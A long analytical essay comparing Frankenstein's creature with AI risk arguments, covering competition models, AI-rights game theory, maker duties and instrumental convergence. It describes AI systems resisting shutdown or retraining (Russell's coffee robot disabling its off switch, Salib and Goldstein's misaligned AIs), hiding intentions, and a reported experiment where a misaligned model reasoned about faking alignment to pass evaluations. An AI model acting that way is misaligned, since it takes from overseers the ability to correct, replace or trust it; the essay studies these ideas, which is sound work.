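### How the model works

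Dominy and Yeakel used the Lotka-Volterra competition model, a pair of equations that biologists also use to study invasive species. In the form that *Populations & Ecosystems* gives, with the letters changed to suit the novel, the equation for humans is:

dH/dt = rH(1 − (H + aC)/K)

H is the number of humans, C is the number of creatures, and dH/dt is how fast the human population is changing. The growth rate r is how fast a small human population grows when resources are plentiful. The carrying capacity K is the number of humans the land could support if there were no creatures. The coefficient a measures how much each creature competes with humans. If a is 1.2, each creature uses as much of the resources humans need as 1.2 extra humans would. The expression in the outer brackets is the fraction of the carrying capacity still unused. The human population grows when this is positive and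 shrinks when it is negative.

The creatures have a matching equation, with their own growth rate s, their own carrying capacity L, and a coefficient b for the effect of one human on creatures:

dC/dt = sC(1 − (C + bH)/L)

An invented example shows how one species can replace the other. Suppose the land can support 100 of either species (the unit could be millions), so K and L are both 100. Let a be 1.2 and b be 0.8.

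If a handful of creatures enter a land of 100 humans, C is nearly zero and the bracket for the creatures is 1 − (0.8 × 100)/100, or 0.2. This is positive, so the creatures increase. If a handful of humans instead enter a land of 100 creatures, the bracket for the humans is 1 − (1.2 × 100)/100, or −0.2, so the humans die out. *Competition*, a textbook chapter, calls the condition for a successful entry the invasion criterion.

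The two populations can't both survive at steady sizes either. That would require both brackets to be zero, so that H + 1.2C = 100 and C + 0.8H = 100. The only solution is 500 creatures and minus 500 humans, which is impossible. The creatures therefore rise to 100 and the humans fall to zero.

Under these equations, a slight advantage isn't always enough for this, contrary to popular versions of the principle. If a falls from 1.2 to 0.9 and b stays at 0.8, each creature still hurts humans more than a human hurts creatures. But a few humans can now increase among 100 creatures, because their bracket is 1 − 0.9, or 0.1. The populations settle at about 36 humans and 71 creatures. With equal carrying capacities, the creatures are certain to displace humans only if a is above 1 and b is below 1. If both are below 1, the species coexist. If both are above 1, either can win, depending on which starts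 with the larger numbers. *Synthetic Ecosystems* gives the same three outcomes for the model in general.

The invasion tests do not depend on the growth rates r and s. When one species is bound to win, as in the first example, the estimate that creatures multiply 1.5 times as fast as humans affects when the extinction happens, but not whether it does. Whether it happens depends on the carrying capacities and on a and b, which nobody can measure for a species that has never existed.

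### Why the refuge makes things worse

The creature offers to live in South America to keep his kind and humans apart. In the model, this separation is the main reason the creatures are so dangerous.

In the example, a pair that arrives in a land full of humans begins to multiply at a fifth of its full rate, because the bracket is 0.2. In an empty land the bracket is almost 1, so the same pair multiplies almost five times as fast. If the full rate is 1 per cent a year, the pair's descendants would take about 1,300 years to reach a million in the empty land and about 6,600 in the full one. South America in 1816 was thinly populated, so the time needed there would lie somewhere in between. Once the creatures had filled the continent, they would reach Europe in large numbers instead of as a single pair.

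A refuge can even change which species wins. If a and b were both 1.2, a pair of creatures in a crowded Europe would die out, but a large enough population that had grown elsewhere could move in and displace the humans. This would fit The Christian Science Monitor's account, in which Europe might hold out on its own but humans lose once the creatures settle South America.

In UC Merced's *The Real Horror of 'Frankenstein'* (2016), Yeakel suggests that the creature's offer may therefore have been "somewhat treacherous". Smithsonian magazine goes further and has the creature realize that South America is a great place to start a family. He says nothing like this in the novel, where he wants to live where no human will ever see him. Whether Victor could have trusted the promise depends on what the creature knew and intended, which the equations don't include. They would predict the same population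 growth in South America whether or not the pair were sincere.

### Problems with the calculation

In the study's abstract, which Wang reproduces in *Professor Dominy's new paper*, Dominy and Yeakel conclude that Victor's decision has "empirical justification". This is too strong. The human populations were real, but they had to guess the creatures' growth rate and competitive strength from a few lines of fiction about one individual. Their result shows that Victor's fear is coherent and could come true under some assumptions, but it can't show that those assumptions are likely. Dartmouth's own statement calls the study merely a thought experiment.

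The creatures might also be unable to breed. Marc Cadotte, an ecologist at the University of Toronto, told The Christian Science Monitor that it was a big assumption to think beings built from dead body parts could reproduce. Even if they could, modern biology suggests that the creature would not pass on his enormous size, because Victor produced it by assembling him on a large scale, which would not change what his cells pass on. If Victor used human reproductive organs, any children would be ordinary humans who took after the people those organs came from, so there would be no second species to compete with ours. Victor couldn't have known this in the 1790s, so it is a stronger objection to the calculation than to his reasoning.

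In *How 'Frankenstein' Rescued Humans from Extinction*, Tayag objects that the companion might refuse to mate, as she does in the television series *Penny Dreadful*. Tayag thinks Victor and the scientists both overlooked this, but Victor did consider that she might find the creature disgusting and leave him, and took it as another reason to fear the two of them.

Victor also never considers making the companion sterile, though he is assembling her piece by piece and the creature has asked for company, not children. Making her sterile would have let him keep his promise and removed the danger from descendants. It would have been a grave thing to do without her consent, though she didn't consent to being destroyed either, and Victor might not have been sure of doing it correctly. He would still have had reason to fear that she would be cruel or desert her mate. But his fear for the human race,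 which he treats as decisive, justifies at most making her unable to reproduce.

People already lived in the "vast wilds" of South America. Victor replies to the offer as if the pair would have only wild beasts for company, and the creature, who had wept over the fate of America's original inhabitants, doesn't correct him. Dominy and Yeakel do include the South Americans, who are the first people to disappear in their scenario. So even as proposed, the refuge would protect Europeans only for a time, by moving the danger to South Americans. With people already living there, the promise that no human being would see the creatures again would also be very hard to keep for more than a few generations.

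Cadotte also objected that the model ignores the possibility that creatures and humans might kill each other directly. He further objected that it holds birth rates, death rates and carrying capacity fixed, although modern farming has greatly increased how many people a piece of land can feed. Yeakel responded by calculating the outcome for the present day, with the pair hiding near Manaus in Brazil and a carrying capacity of 10 million people for the Amazon basin. In that scenario, extinction took about 4,460 years.

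This answers only part of the complaint. Yeakel raised the carrying capacity once and then held it at the new level for more than four thousand years. According to Malone, the human population grew sevenfold in the two centuries after the novel appeared, about a twentieth of the time the model covers. People would also have thousands of years to notice what was happening and respond. Victor feared terror, which is a different kind of disaster from a slow loss of food over 160 generations.

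Ecologists also have doubts about the principle. Simha discusses evidence against its predictions and stresses that it depends on resources being scarce. *Synthetic Ecosystems* notes that two species may avoid exclusion when they compete and spread only locally, as humans and creatures might for a long time on a large continent.

### Displacement without a wish to dominate

The equations' most useful feature for premise 4 is that they contain no term for ambition, hatred or a sense of injustice. In the invented example, the creatures replace humans just by eating, having children and leaving humans slightly too little food.

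In *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem* (2022), 10 simulated foragers entered a landscape that already held 100 of another kind. Neither kind had motives, and the newcomers' advantage was that they were less often infertile. They also drove the residents to extinction, in all ten runs, after 654 generations on average. When the advantage was slightly smaller, this took 1,223 generations. Unlike in the two equations, an advantage in breeding was enough to decide the winner in this simulation.

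Things that people make can displace each other too. *Species competition* (2008) defines competition broadly enough to cover anything that grows by consuming shared, finite resources, including rival technologies in a market. *Resource competition and technological diversity* describes researchers using the same type of equation to model how a new technology replaces an old one. In *The end of the line*, Strotz and Lieberman (2023) call steam locomotives a known case of competitive exclusion. No hostility was involved in that displacement, which happened because railway companies bought diesel locomotives and stopped buying steam ones.

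Premise 4 therefore combines the claim that a made mind will want to dominate with the claim that humans will lose their place, and either could be true without the other. Samuel Butler separated them in 1863, when he imagined machines without ambition becoming the superior race. The creature's history could at most support the first claim, and he could never have displaced humanity alone, however much he hated it. A gentle pair of creatures with many descendants might have done so. Someone who fears displacement by AI therefore doesn't need to claim that AI will resent humans or revolt, but does need a reason to think that AI systems would multiply and use up what people need. Instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, is one attempt to supply part of that reason.

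Software can multiply without the mates, pregnancies and childhoods that Victor's "race of devils" would need. A company can copy a trained language model in minutes, and each copy starts with everything the original learned, whereas the creature spent a winter learning to talk. Two creatures would need centuries to become a few thousand, but copies of a single model could reach that number almost immediately. Extinction is also less final for software, because someone can switch off every running copy and later restart the model from a stored file.

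An AI model can be copied as a file, but each running copy needs chips and electricity, which limit how many can run much as food limits an animal population. Data centres also use power, water and land that people want, though this overlap is smaller than between two species that live on the same plants. Unlike children, copies of a model are identical to the original unless developers change them, and it is mostly companies and their customers who decide which models multiply.

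The biggest difference between the creature's kind and AI is in L, the newcomers' carrying capacity. The equations keep L the same however few humans are left, because the acorns the creatures would eat grow without people. AI systems run on chips that people make and power that people supply, so if humanity dwindled today, the capacity for AI would dwindle too. The model would fit AI much better if machines could run the mines, factories and power stations themselves.

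## The creature's offer of peace and the duties of a maker

Victor had promised to make the companion as part of a peace agreement he and the creature negotiate in the hut above Chamonix. Both give reasons, so a reader can judge whether the agreement might have held. The offer counts against premise 4 only if the creature meant it.

### The terms

The creature's offer is partly a treaty and partly a threat. Victor must make a companion for him and hand her over, and the creature must then take her away from Europe and every other place near human beings for good. The creature demands her as "a right which you must not refuse" and says she is all he wants. In return, Victor gets safety for his family and, he hopes, for everyone else. If Victor refuses, the creature will work to destroy him.

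Victor refuses at first, because two such creatures "might desolate the world". The creature replies that he is malicious because he is miserable, and asks why he should pity man more than man pities him. He adds that Victor wouldn't call it murder to throw him into a crevasse. Victor then raises two better objections. The creature longs for human sympathy, so he may tire of exile, return, meet the same hatred, and take revenge with a companion's help. He has also shown so much malice already that his offer may be "a feint".

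The creature swears to keep his word, but his main answer is that solitude made him vicious and "the love of another will destroy the cause of my crimes". If he is right, he won't want to break the agreement once Victor has kept his side of it.

Victor accepts partly out of duty, since he thinks a maker owes his creature whatever happiness he can give. He also accepts out of fear, because he doesn't see how anyone could fight a being who can live in the ice caves of the glaciers. He concludes that justice to both the creature and humanity requires him to agree.

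Victor changes his mind on Orkney. His main reason is fear of a new species, but his strongest is that the companion "might refuse to comply with a compact made before her creation". The creature had sworn only for himself and assumed she would agree, telling Victor that she would be content with his food and "would not deny herself to me", but nobody can make a promise for someone who doesn't exist yet. Her possible refusal also undermines the creature's argument about motive, because if she leaves him, he loses the love that was supposed to end his crimes.

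Victor is right about this, but it hardly excuses what he does next. He could have seen the problem on the glacier, before he promised anything. On Orkney he could still have explained it to the creature and asked for different terms. Instead he tells the creature only that he will never make another being "equal in deformity and wickedness", and by his own account he then banishes every thought that might change his mind. People may sometimes break a promise that turns out to endanger others, but they still owe the other side an explanation and, if possible, something in its place.

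### Why neither could trust the other

Political scientists who study war call this kind of difficulty a commitment problem. Both sides would gain from an agreement, but neither can give the other good reason to believe it will keep its word later.

The order of events makes the problem worse for Victor, because he must deliver the companion first, while the creature has to keep his promise forever. After that, Victor has nothing left to withhold, no way to check that the pair have stayed in South America, and no court to enforce the agreement. The creature can't rely on Victor either, which is why he follows him to Orkney to watch the work.

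Victor breaks the agreement, although the creature can punish him. The creature's restraint on the journey is weak evidence in his favour, because he had every reason to behave well while he was waiting for the companion.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), first circulated in 2024, identifies a commitment problem between people and future AI systems. The article never mentions *Frankenstein*, so the comparison with the creature is not Salib and Goldstein's.

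The AI systems they have in mind can plan ahead and predict what people will do. The systems are also misaligned, meaning that they pursue something other than what their makers or users intend. They are moderately powerful, with some chance against humanity but not enough strength to fight without risk. Under present law, such a system is the property of the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. A system that is shut down can't achieve its goal, so it has a reason to resist. If it did, the police and the government would side with the company.

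In the model, each side can attack or ignore the other. A human attack means shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. An AI attack means anything that stops humans from pursuing their own goals. The first number in each cell is the AIs' payoff, and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
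| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get a payoff of 3,000 by ignoring humans too and 5,000 by attacking. If humans attack, the AIs get nothing by ignoring them and 1,000 by fighting back. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if they had left each other alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

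The creature proposes the bottom right cell, in which the two sides ignore each other. He also claims, in effect, that the table gets his preferences wrong. He wants company more than anything he could seize, so once he has a companion, he will prefer peace to war. If that is true and Victor can rely on it, the dilemma disappears. Salib and Goldstein accept that humans and AIs might be playing a different game, such as one where each side prefers peace as long as the other keeps it. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Victor can't tell which game he is in, because he can't see what the creature really wants.

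Threatening to punish the AIs doesn't help in this model, since they already expect humans to shut them down. Similarly, people would kill the creature on sight, so the law can threaten him with little worse. A treaty not to fight doesn't help either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

A right not to be needlessly shut down or reprogrammed looks more promising. In one version of the model, humans may still make AIs work for them but have to treat them a little better. The AIs then obey, because obeying gets them 1,500 and fighting would get them only 1,000. The humans get 3,500. But this peace is fragile, because if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans can't give the AIs the 1,000 they need and still keep the 3,000 they could get by ignoring them. Humans also give something up each time they honour such rights, so the AIs would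 have reason to doubt that humans would keep honouring them.

### Peace through small trades

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the basic private-law rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, own property and sue people who injure them. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. Courts can enforce a bargain of that size. In the model, each side gains 3 from every trade and can keep trading, whereas a successful attack gains the attacker 5,000 once and ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it would have by attacking.

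This calculation leaves out discounting, which means counting a later gain as worth less than an immediate one. The article says that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. With the article's own numbers, that is true only if the discount stays below 0.06 per cent per trade. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000, which is less than the gain from attacking. The discount might well be small enough, since the article's scenario involves many billions of agreements, but a side that expected trade to end soon would have a strong reason to strike first.

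Even if both sides discount future gains only slightly, peace depends on what each expects the other to do. A side that keeps trading while the other attacks gets nothing, so fear alone can restart the war. Salib and Goldstein want to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak, because giving something up would make humans' intention to cooperate believable. They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. In one randomized trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace.

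Humans also need something to sell. A lawyer who could do her own taxes in half an hour still saves money by paying an accountant $300 if she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI that is better than humans at everything might still hire people to look after its servers if it was short of chips and had better uses for the chips it had. But if it was short of energy, which people also need to live, it would do better to take the energy and let them starve. The creature's descendants were dangerous in Dominy and Yeakel's model because they, too, needed the same resources as humans.

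The creature's agreement is almost the opposite of this proposal. The two sides make one large exchange and never deal with each other again, so neither has any future trade to lose. The closest thing in the novel to regular trade is the winter he spends beside the De Laceys' cottage. His firewood leaves Felix free to repair the cottage and work in the garden, and the family unknowingly teaches the creature to speak. Both sides gain for months, until the family sees him and gives up three months' rent and the garden's produce to get away. Salib and Goldstein assume that both sides follow their incentives, but Felix accepts this loss out of fright.

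Victor's point about the companion is less of a problem for this proposal than for the creature's oath. Companies keep training new models, and a new one with different goals wouldn't be bound by anything an earlier one had agreed to. But it would have access to the same courts and profitable trades, which would give it its own reasons to keep the peace. The companion would have had no such incentive, because the creature's plan offered her only exile in South America with a mate she hadn't chosen.

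Some rights for AIs would not make people safer. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs own property and trade, but they would deny them full privacy and a right to improve themselves. They would also deny AIs a right to reproduce, because AIs could soon far outnumber humans. Reproduction is also what Victor fears most from the creature and his companion.

### What a maker owes

Salib and Goldstein's argument for AI rights doesn't depend on whether an AI can suffer, because the rights are there to protect people. The creature argues from what Victor owes him. On the glacier, Victor largely agrees and, at least for the moment, accepts a duty that doesn't depend on affection. He pities the creature, then looks at him and feels horror again. He decides that since he can't sympathize with the creature, he has no right to withhold the small amount of happiness he can still give.

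The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza defend such duties in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015). They argue that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. There could be AIs that don't differ from humans in any relevant way, and those AIs would deserve the same consideration as humans. Being made of different material, or being made by someone, is not a relevant difference.

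Schwitzgebel and Garza also reject the idea that a maker may end an AI's life at will because the AI owes its life to the maker. They imagine a robot with a humanlike mind that costs its owner ten dollars a month to maintain. The owner would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription, and calls the robot ungrateful when it objects. They think the owner is wrong, because makers owe such beings more than they owe human strangers, much as parents owe more to their own children. Makers brought these beings into existence and largely decided what they would be like. Victor is a good example of a maker with such duties, since he expected gratitude from his creature and then rejected it for a face he had chosen himself.

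Eileen Hunt, who would extend a parent's duty of care to intelligent machines, makes a similar case from the novel itself. In *Artificial Life After Frankenstein*, she asks what people owe to the artificial creatures they make, including genetically modified people. She also challenges the fear that artificial life will end the world or extinguish love, a fear people often treat as a reason not to ask what they owe.

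A maker owes much more under the parental model than under Salib and Goldstein's. Their AIs earn what they get by trading, while a child doesn't have to offer anything in exchange for care. If companies had the duties of parents, they could hardly justify making AIs to sell the AIs' work. The creature uses both kinds of argument. He says Victor owes him happiness for having made him, yet he offers good behaviour in return for it.

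### Whether to make such beings at all

The simplest objection is that present machines may feel nothing, in which case nobody owes them anything for their own sake. The novel doesn't help answer this, because the creature obviously suffers. Schwitzgebel and Garza can accept the objection, since they defend the rights of possible AIs, not present ones. But their argument then has no practical force until someone can tell which machines feel. Salib and Goldstein point out that science is far from being able to do so. Some theories tie consciousness to the flow of information, others to quantum effects in living brains or to having a body, and some theorists think it is an illusion.

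They conclude that even people who care mainly about the suffering of AIs should argue for rights on grounds of human safety. Behaviour is easier to observe than feeling, and humans have a poor record of granting rights that burden them out of kindness, as factory farms show. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) similarly finds that many of the reasons for giving AIs legal standing have nothing to do with their welfare. This approach is a sensible way to make progress while the science is unsettled, but it can't show that shutting down a machine would wrong it, as a complaint like the creature's requires.

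The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks people should avoid the problem by never building machines that have claims on them. By "slaves", *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) means servants that people own. Bryson argues there that people design robots and choose their goals, so they are responsible for whether a robot has such claims and would be wrong to build one that did.

Bryson's argument is a strong criticism of Victor at Ingolstadt, where he makes a being with needs and never asks who will meet them. On Orkney he does roughly what she recommends and refuses to make a second one. But the first creature already exists, has a claim on him, and suffers from the refusal. Bryson's rule is good advice before a maker starts but gives little guidance once he has broken it.

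Schwitzgebel and Garza partly agree with her, advising against building AIs whose moral status is unclear. This advice is hard to follow while philosophers disagree about what gives a machine moral status. A cautious company might have to stop building advanced systems altogether, while a careless one could justify continuing by citing a philosopher who thinks its systems feel nothing.

### Whether rights would hand over power

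Victor worries that a companion would make the creature more dangerous, and rights could make an AI more dangerous too. Salib and Goldstein admit that an AI might use its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer feared humans or gained from trading with them. It would then have no reason to keep the peace. They still expect rights to do more good than harm, because in their model a moderately powerful AI without rights is almost certain to attack. At worst, rights would postpone the war and make it harder for humans to win.

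Their conclusion depends on that starting point. If training makes most AIs cooperative even without rights, war is much less likely to begin with, and people have more to lose by letting AIs grow rich. Rights might also make a weak AI dangerous by letting it lawfully buy hardware and hire people. They answer that an AI so close to being dangerous could already gather resources by persuading people or copying itself across the internet, so it was never really weak. This answer is too quick, because a company might have such an AI firmly under control until the law let the AI have a bank account.

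To limit the danger, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to buy weapons and political influence, and it could require them to record how they used their computing power. Fines would begin to work on AIs that own property, because they would have something to lose. Salib and Goldstein also expect that people would take the rights away if AIs did something terrible. That is reassuring for humans, but the AIs would have to believe that people wouldn't revoke their rights for a lesser reason.

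More recent proposals differ on how much control people should keep. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give an AI the right to own its computing resources and its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and would make this right as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. It considers the objection that a superintelligent AI might accept such a contract only while it was useful, much as Victor worries that the creature's offer is a feint. Part of its answer is that AIs would need the contract for protection against each other as well as against humans. The creature, as the only one of his kind, never had this reason to keep an agreement. But the answer assumes that there will be several AIs of roughly equal strength, and that they won't find it easier to join forces against people.

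*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* leaves humans more control. It compares conflicts between AIs and people to the conflicts between human rights that courts routinely settle, and argues that AIs can have rights without becoming impossible to switch off. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that legal personhood wouldn't entitle an AI to roam free, any more than it does a human. People can also take an AI offline temporarily without permanently harming it, so safety and rights may conflict less often than they seem.

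Victor could not ask the companion to accept the terms before he brought her to life. He could only leave her lifeless, or wake her and live with whatever she chose to do. Before releasing a new model, developers can run it in a closed setting, ask it what it would do and whether it accepts the terms, and stop it if they don't like the answer. But they may not get an honest answer. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned version of its model Claude. During testing, the model reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned and hide its real goal until it had passed every evaluation.

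## Whether a dangerous AI needs the creature's motives

Premise 5 is that AI will be the kind of mind the other premises describe, one that reasons like a human, fights to leave an inferior position, and then seeks to dominate. Some of the people who most fear AI disagree. They expect a dangerous AI to have motives quite unlike the creature's, and they agree with many of their opponents that resentment of low status is a human trait.

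### Rebellion as an inherited trait

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, called the resentful robots of early science fiction "outright silly". Yudkowsky is a self-taught AI theorist who later became one of the best-known people warning that AI could cause human extinction. For millions of years, he argues, humans and their ancestors lived in groups where politics largely decided who ate and who found the best mates. People therefore evolved emotions that lead them to notice exploitation, resent it, and replace the chief when they get the chance. Yudkowsky sees no reason for such complicated emotions to appear by themselves in a program. Even programmers who bred AIs by a process like evolution would have to recreate the particular pressures on human ancestors to produce these emotions.

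Yudkowsky also explains why human rebels justify themselves. When several equally able people want to be chief, the one who wrongly believes he would do far better than the rest can make the best promises without lying. Evolution therefore favours people who sincerely believe that they seek power for everyone's good. He thinks an AI that tried to exterminate humanity would not make a speech about humans having become obsolete.

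The creature is very human in the way he justifies himself at length to Victor and again to Walton. He has no ancestors to inherit resentment from, but Victor built him partly from human remains, so he may have got the capacity for it along with a human brain. Similarly, Bostrom (2012) writes in *The Superintelligent Will* that a digital mind copied directly from a human brain might inherit that person's motives.

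The psychologist Steven Pinker draws a reassuring conclusion from the same evolutionary history, arguing in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018) that people confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence helps an agent reach its goals but doesn't supply them. Humans combine it with a desire to beat rivals and amass resources because they are products of natural selection, which is competitive. A designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

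In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. Orangutans are highly intelligent but live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. Males of both species fight over mates, so Zador and LeCun suspect that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. These animals are good evidence against any general law that intelligent beings will want to dominate.

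In *The Problem with Intelligence*, the Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave (2020) offers a historical explanation of why so many people expect intelligent machines to dominate us. He starts with Plato, who wanted philosophers to be kings, and Aristotle, who thought that people with less reason were slaves by nature. Europeans revived Aristotle's argument to justify their colonies, and supporters of eugenics later used intelligence tests to rank races and classes. Cave suggests that people who grow up with the idea that the cleverest should rule will understandably fear that cleverer machines will enslave them. He adds that affluent white men, who often warn most loudly about superintelligence, belong to the group that has gained most from this idea.

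This history explains why the fear comes easily, but a fear with a discreditable history can still be justified. The history also fits Čapek's robot Radius, who despises humans because they are less skilful than he is, better than it fits Shelley's creature. The creature never argues that his intelligence gives him a right to rule. On Orkney, he claims to be Victor's master because he has the power to make Victor wretched.

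### What else an AI might lack

Yudkowsky argues, against the sceptics, that a mind without our evolutionary history would lack our restraints as well as our resentment. Human selfishness has limits, he writes, because it exists alongside other instincts and because becoming a threat to society often did our ancestors no good. A machine that valued itself above everything would be selfish in the way a bacterium is, without those limits. People also stay loyal to friends when loyalty no longer benefits them. An AI would see that alliances with its equals were useful, but unless it was designed to be loyal, it would have no reason to keep them once it was far more powerful than its allies. Salib and Goldstein's proposal for peace through trade has the same weakness.

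The New Atlantis' *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* misreads Yudkowsky as saying that advanced machines would be too far above human thinking to bother wiping people out. In the sentence it quotes, he supposes that an AI does try to exterminate humanity, and objects only to the idea that it would make a speech. The essay argues more convincingly that if machine psychology is really so different from ours, people may never understand it well enough to guarantee that the machines will be kind.

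### From a harmless goal to a dangerous plan

Instrumental convergence is the usual argument that an AI could be dangerous without resenting anyone. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro explains it with a chess-playing robot, an example he chose because it sounds harmless. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so if it is intelligent enough to see this, it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. It also has a reason to take more computers, because they would help it play better.

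Bostrom divides the argument into two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Pinker, who holds a very similar view, takes comfort that a clever machine needn't seek power, but Bostrom is alarmed that it needn't care about people either.

His other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that an agent is usually more likely to achieve its final goal, whatever that is, if it stays in operation, keeps the same goal, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and gets more resources. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, but Bostrom thinks the word misleads people into imagining an urge. Most people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it.

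Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, often uses the example of a robot that fetches coffee. To illustrate the reasoning with invented numbers, suppose the robot scores 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and always chooses the plan with the highest expected score. There is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. It could disable its off switch before it leaves, but the delay would create a 1 per cent chance of finding the café closed.

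The robot disables the switch because doing so raises its expected score from 0.90 to 0.99. Nobody has mistreated this robot, and it has no objection to fetching coffee. It doesn't value its own survival, because only the coffee counts towards its score.

Bostrom gives the example of an AI that calculates the digits of pi, an endless task in which more hardware always produces more digits. People use resources that the AI could turn into hardware, and they might switch it off. It could still cooperate with them for years while that was the best way to get more digits. If it ever expected to calculate more by destroying humanity, Bostrom warns, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". The creature tells Victor what he wants and threatens him if he doesn't get it, whereas this AI would have no complaint to make and a good reason to keep its intentions hidden.

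An AI could also dominate people without wishing to rule them. The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, whether or not it ever does. By that definition, a sufficiently powerful AI would dominate humanity even if its only goal were to calculate pi. Premise 4 is that the made mind will seek domination, but this AI might acquire it as a by-product.

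Omohundro mentions one unusual case in which a machine might become vengeful. An agent could change its own goals so that it valued punishing anyone who harmed it, even when this left it worse off, and then let others see the change so that they had a reason to leave it alone. If someone harmed it anyway, it would carry out its threat, as the creature does when he kills Elizabeth after Victor breaks his promise. But the machine would have adopted revenge as a deterrent, whereas the creature tells Walton that he was the slave of an impulse.

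### The sceptics' replies

LeCun and Russell argued publicly online about the coffee robot after *Don't Fear the Terminator* appeared. LeCun pointed out that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. He also thought that designers would have to be extraordinarily stupid to build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective, and that they could correct the objective if it caused trouble.

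In the example above, the designers can easily keep the robot from touching the switch by deducting more than 0.09 points if it does. But if the chance of someone switching the robot off rises from 10 to 50 per cent, the penalty has to be more than 0.49. The designers must also think of every other harmful shortcut, such as taking a route where nobody can reach the robot or telling the person in charge that all is well, and it is difficult to list them all before a very capable machine finds one that is missing.

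An AI may keep using resources even after it finishes its task. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check is less useful than the one before, but the AI will continue if checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do.

LeCun's example of a corrected objective was Facebook, which had stopped maximizing clicks after seeing the bad effects. Russell thought the same example supported him, because a company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both were right about Facebook, but they disagreed about whether people would always get the chance to correct a more powerful system. Russell took his case to a wider public in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on his 2019 book *Human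 Compatible*. His remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. A robot that aims to avoid harm has a reason to let someone switch it off if that person would do so only when it was about to cause harm.

Pinker objects that the scenario refutes itself because it requires an AI brilliant enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to see that nobody wanted a town flooded or a person turned into paperclips. He considers understanding what people mean part of intelligence. This is a good objection to stories in which the AI misunderstands its instructions, but it doesn't affect the coffee robot, which could know that its owner wants the switch to work. The creature likewise knows that murder is wrong, and is even disgusted by it, but still commits it.

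In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes the more careful objection that agents will not necessarily pursue power even if it is useful for many goals, let alone pursue it until humanity permanently loses control. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

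Thorstad is right that the argument needs this extra step. The coffee robot is dangerous partly because it cares about only one thing. But his example depends on an ordinary person's scruples, and Yudkowsky says nobody can assume a machine will have those. The disagreement is then about whether training will give AI systems scruples strong enough to outweigh what they could gain.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the argument by working out what follows if nobody knows an agent's goals. He assumes that the agent is good at pursuing whatever it values and that every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. Suppose one choice keeps three of four possible outcomes open, and the other leads only to the fourth. There is a three in four chance that the agent's favourite is among the first three, so the agent will usually prefer to keep its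 options open.

But often neither of two choices clearly gives an agent more power. One might bring more money and the other more safety from being switched off, and which is better depends on the agent's goals. Tarsney finds that instrumental convergence predicts nothing in such cases. It predicts more about an agent with a good chance of getting almost absolute power, which would help with nearly any goal. The argument is therefore stronger for systems whose failures would do the most harm than for limited systems that people can test safely.

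### Language models and human motives

Yudkowsky's argument about resentment is less convincing for language models than for the AI he imagined in 2001. He was right that resentment wouldn't appear by accident in source code, but a language model learns from text full of grievances, strikes, feuds and revolutions. To predict what a humiliated servant in a novel will say next, it has to represent something of how humiliation affects people. It may therefore pick up from human writing the resentment that evolution gave people.

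That makes premise 5 somewhat more plausible. But a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone, and a model that writes resentful speeches may likewise have no lasting tendency to act on them. Later training may also weaken what the model learned from text, or give it aims that no human has.

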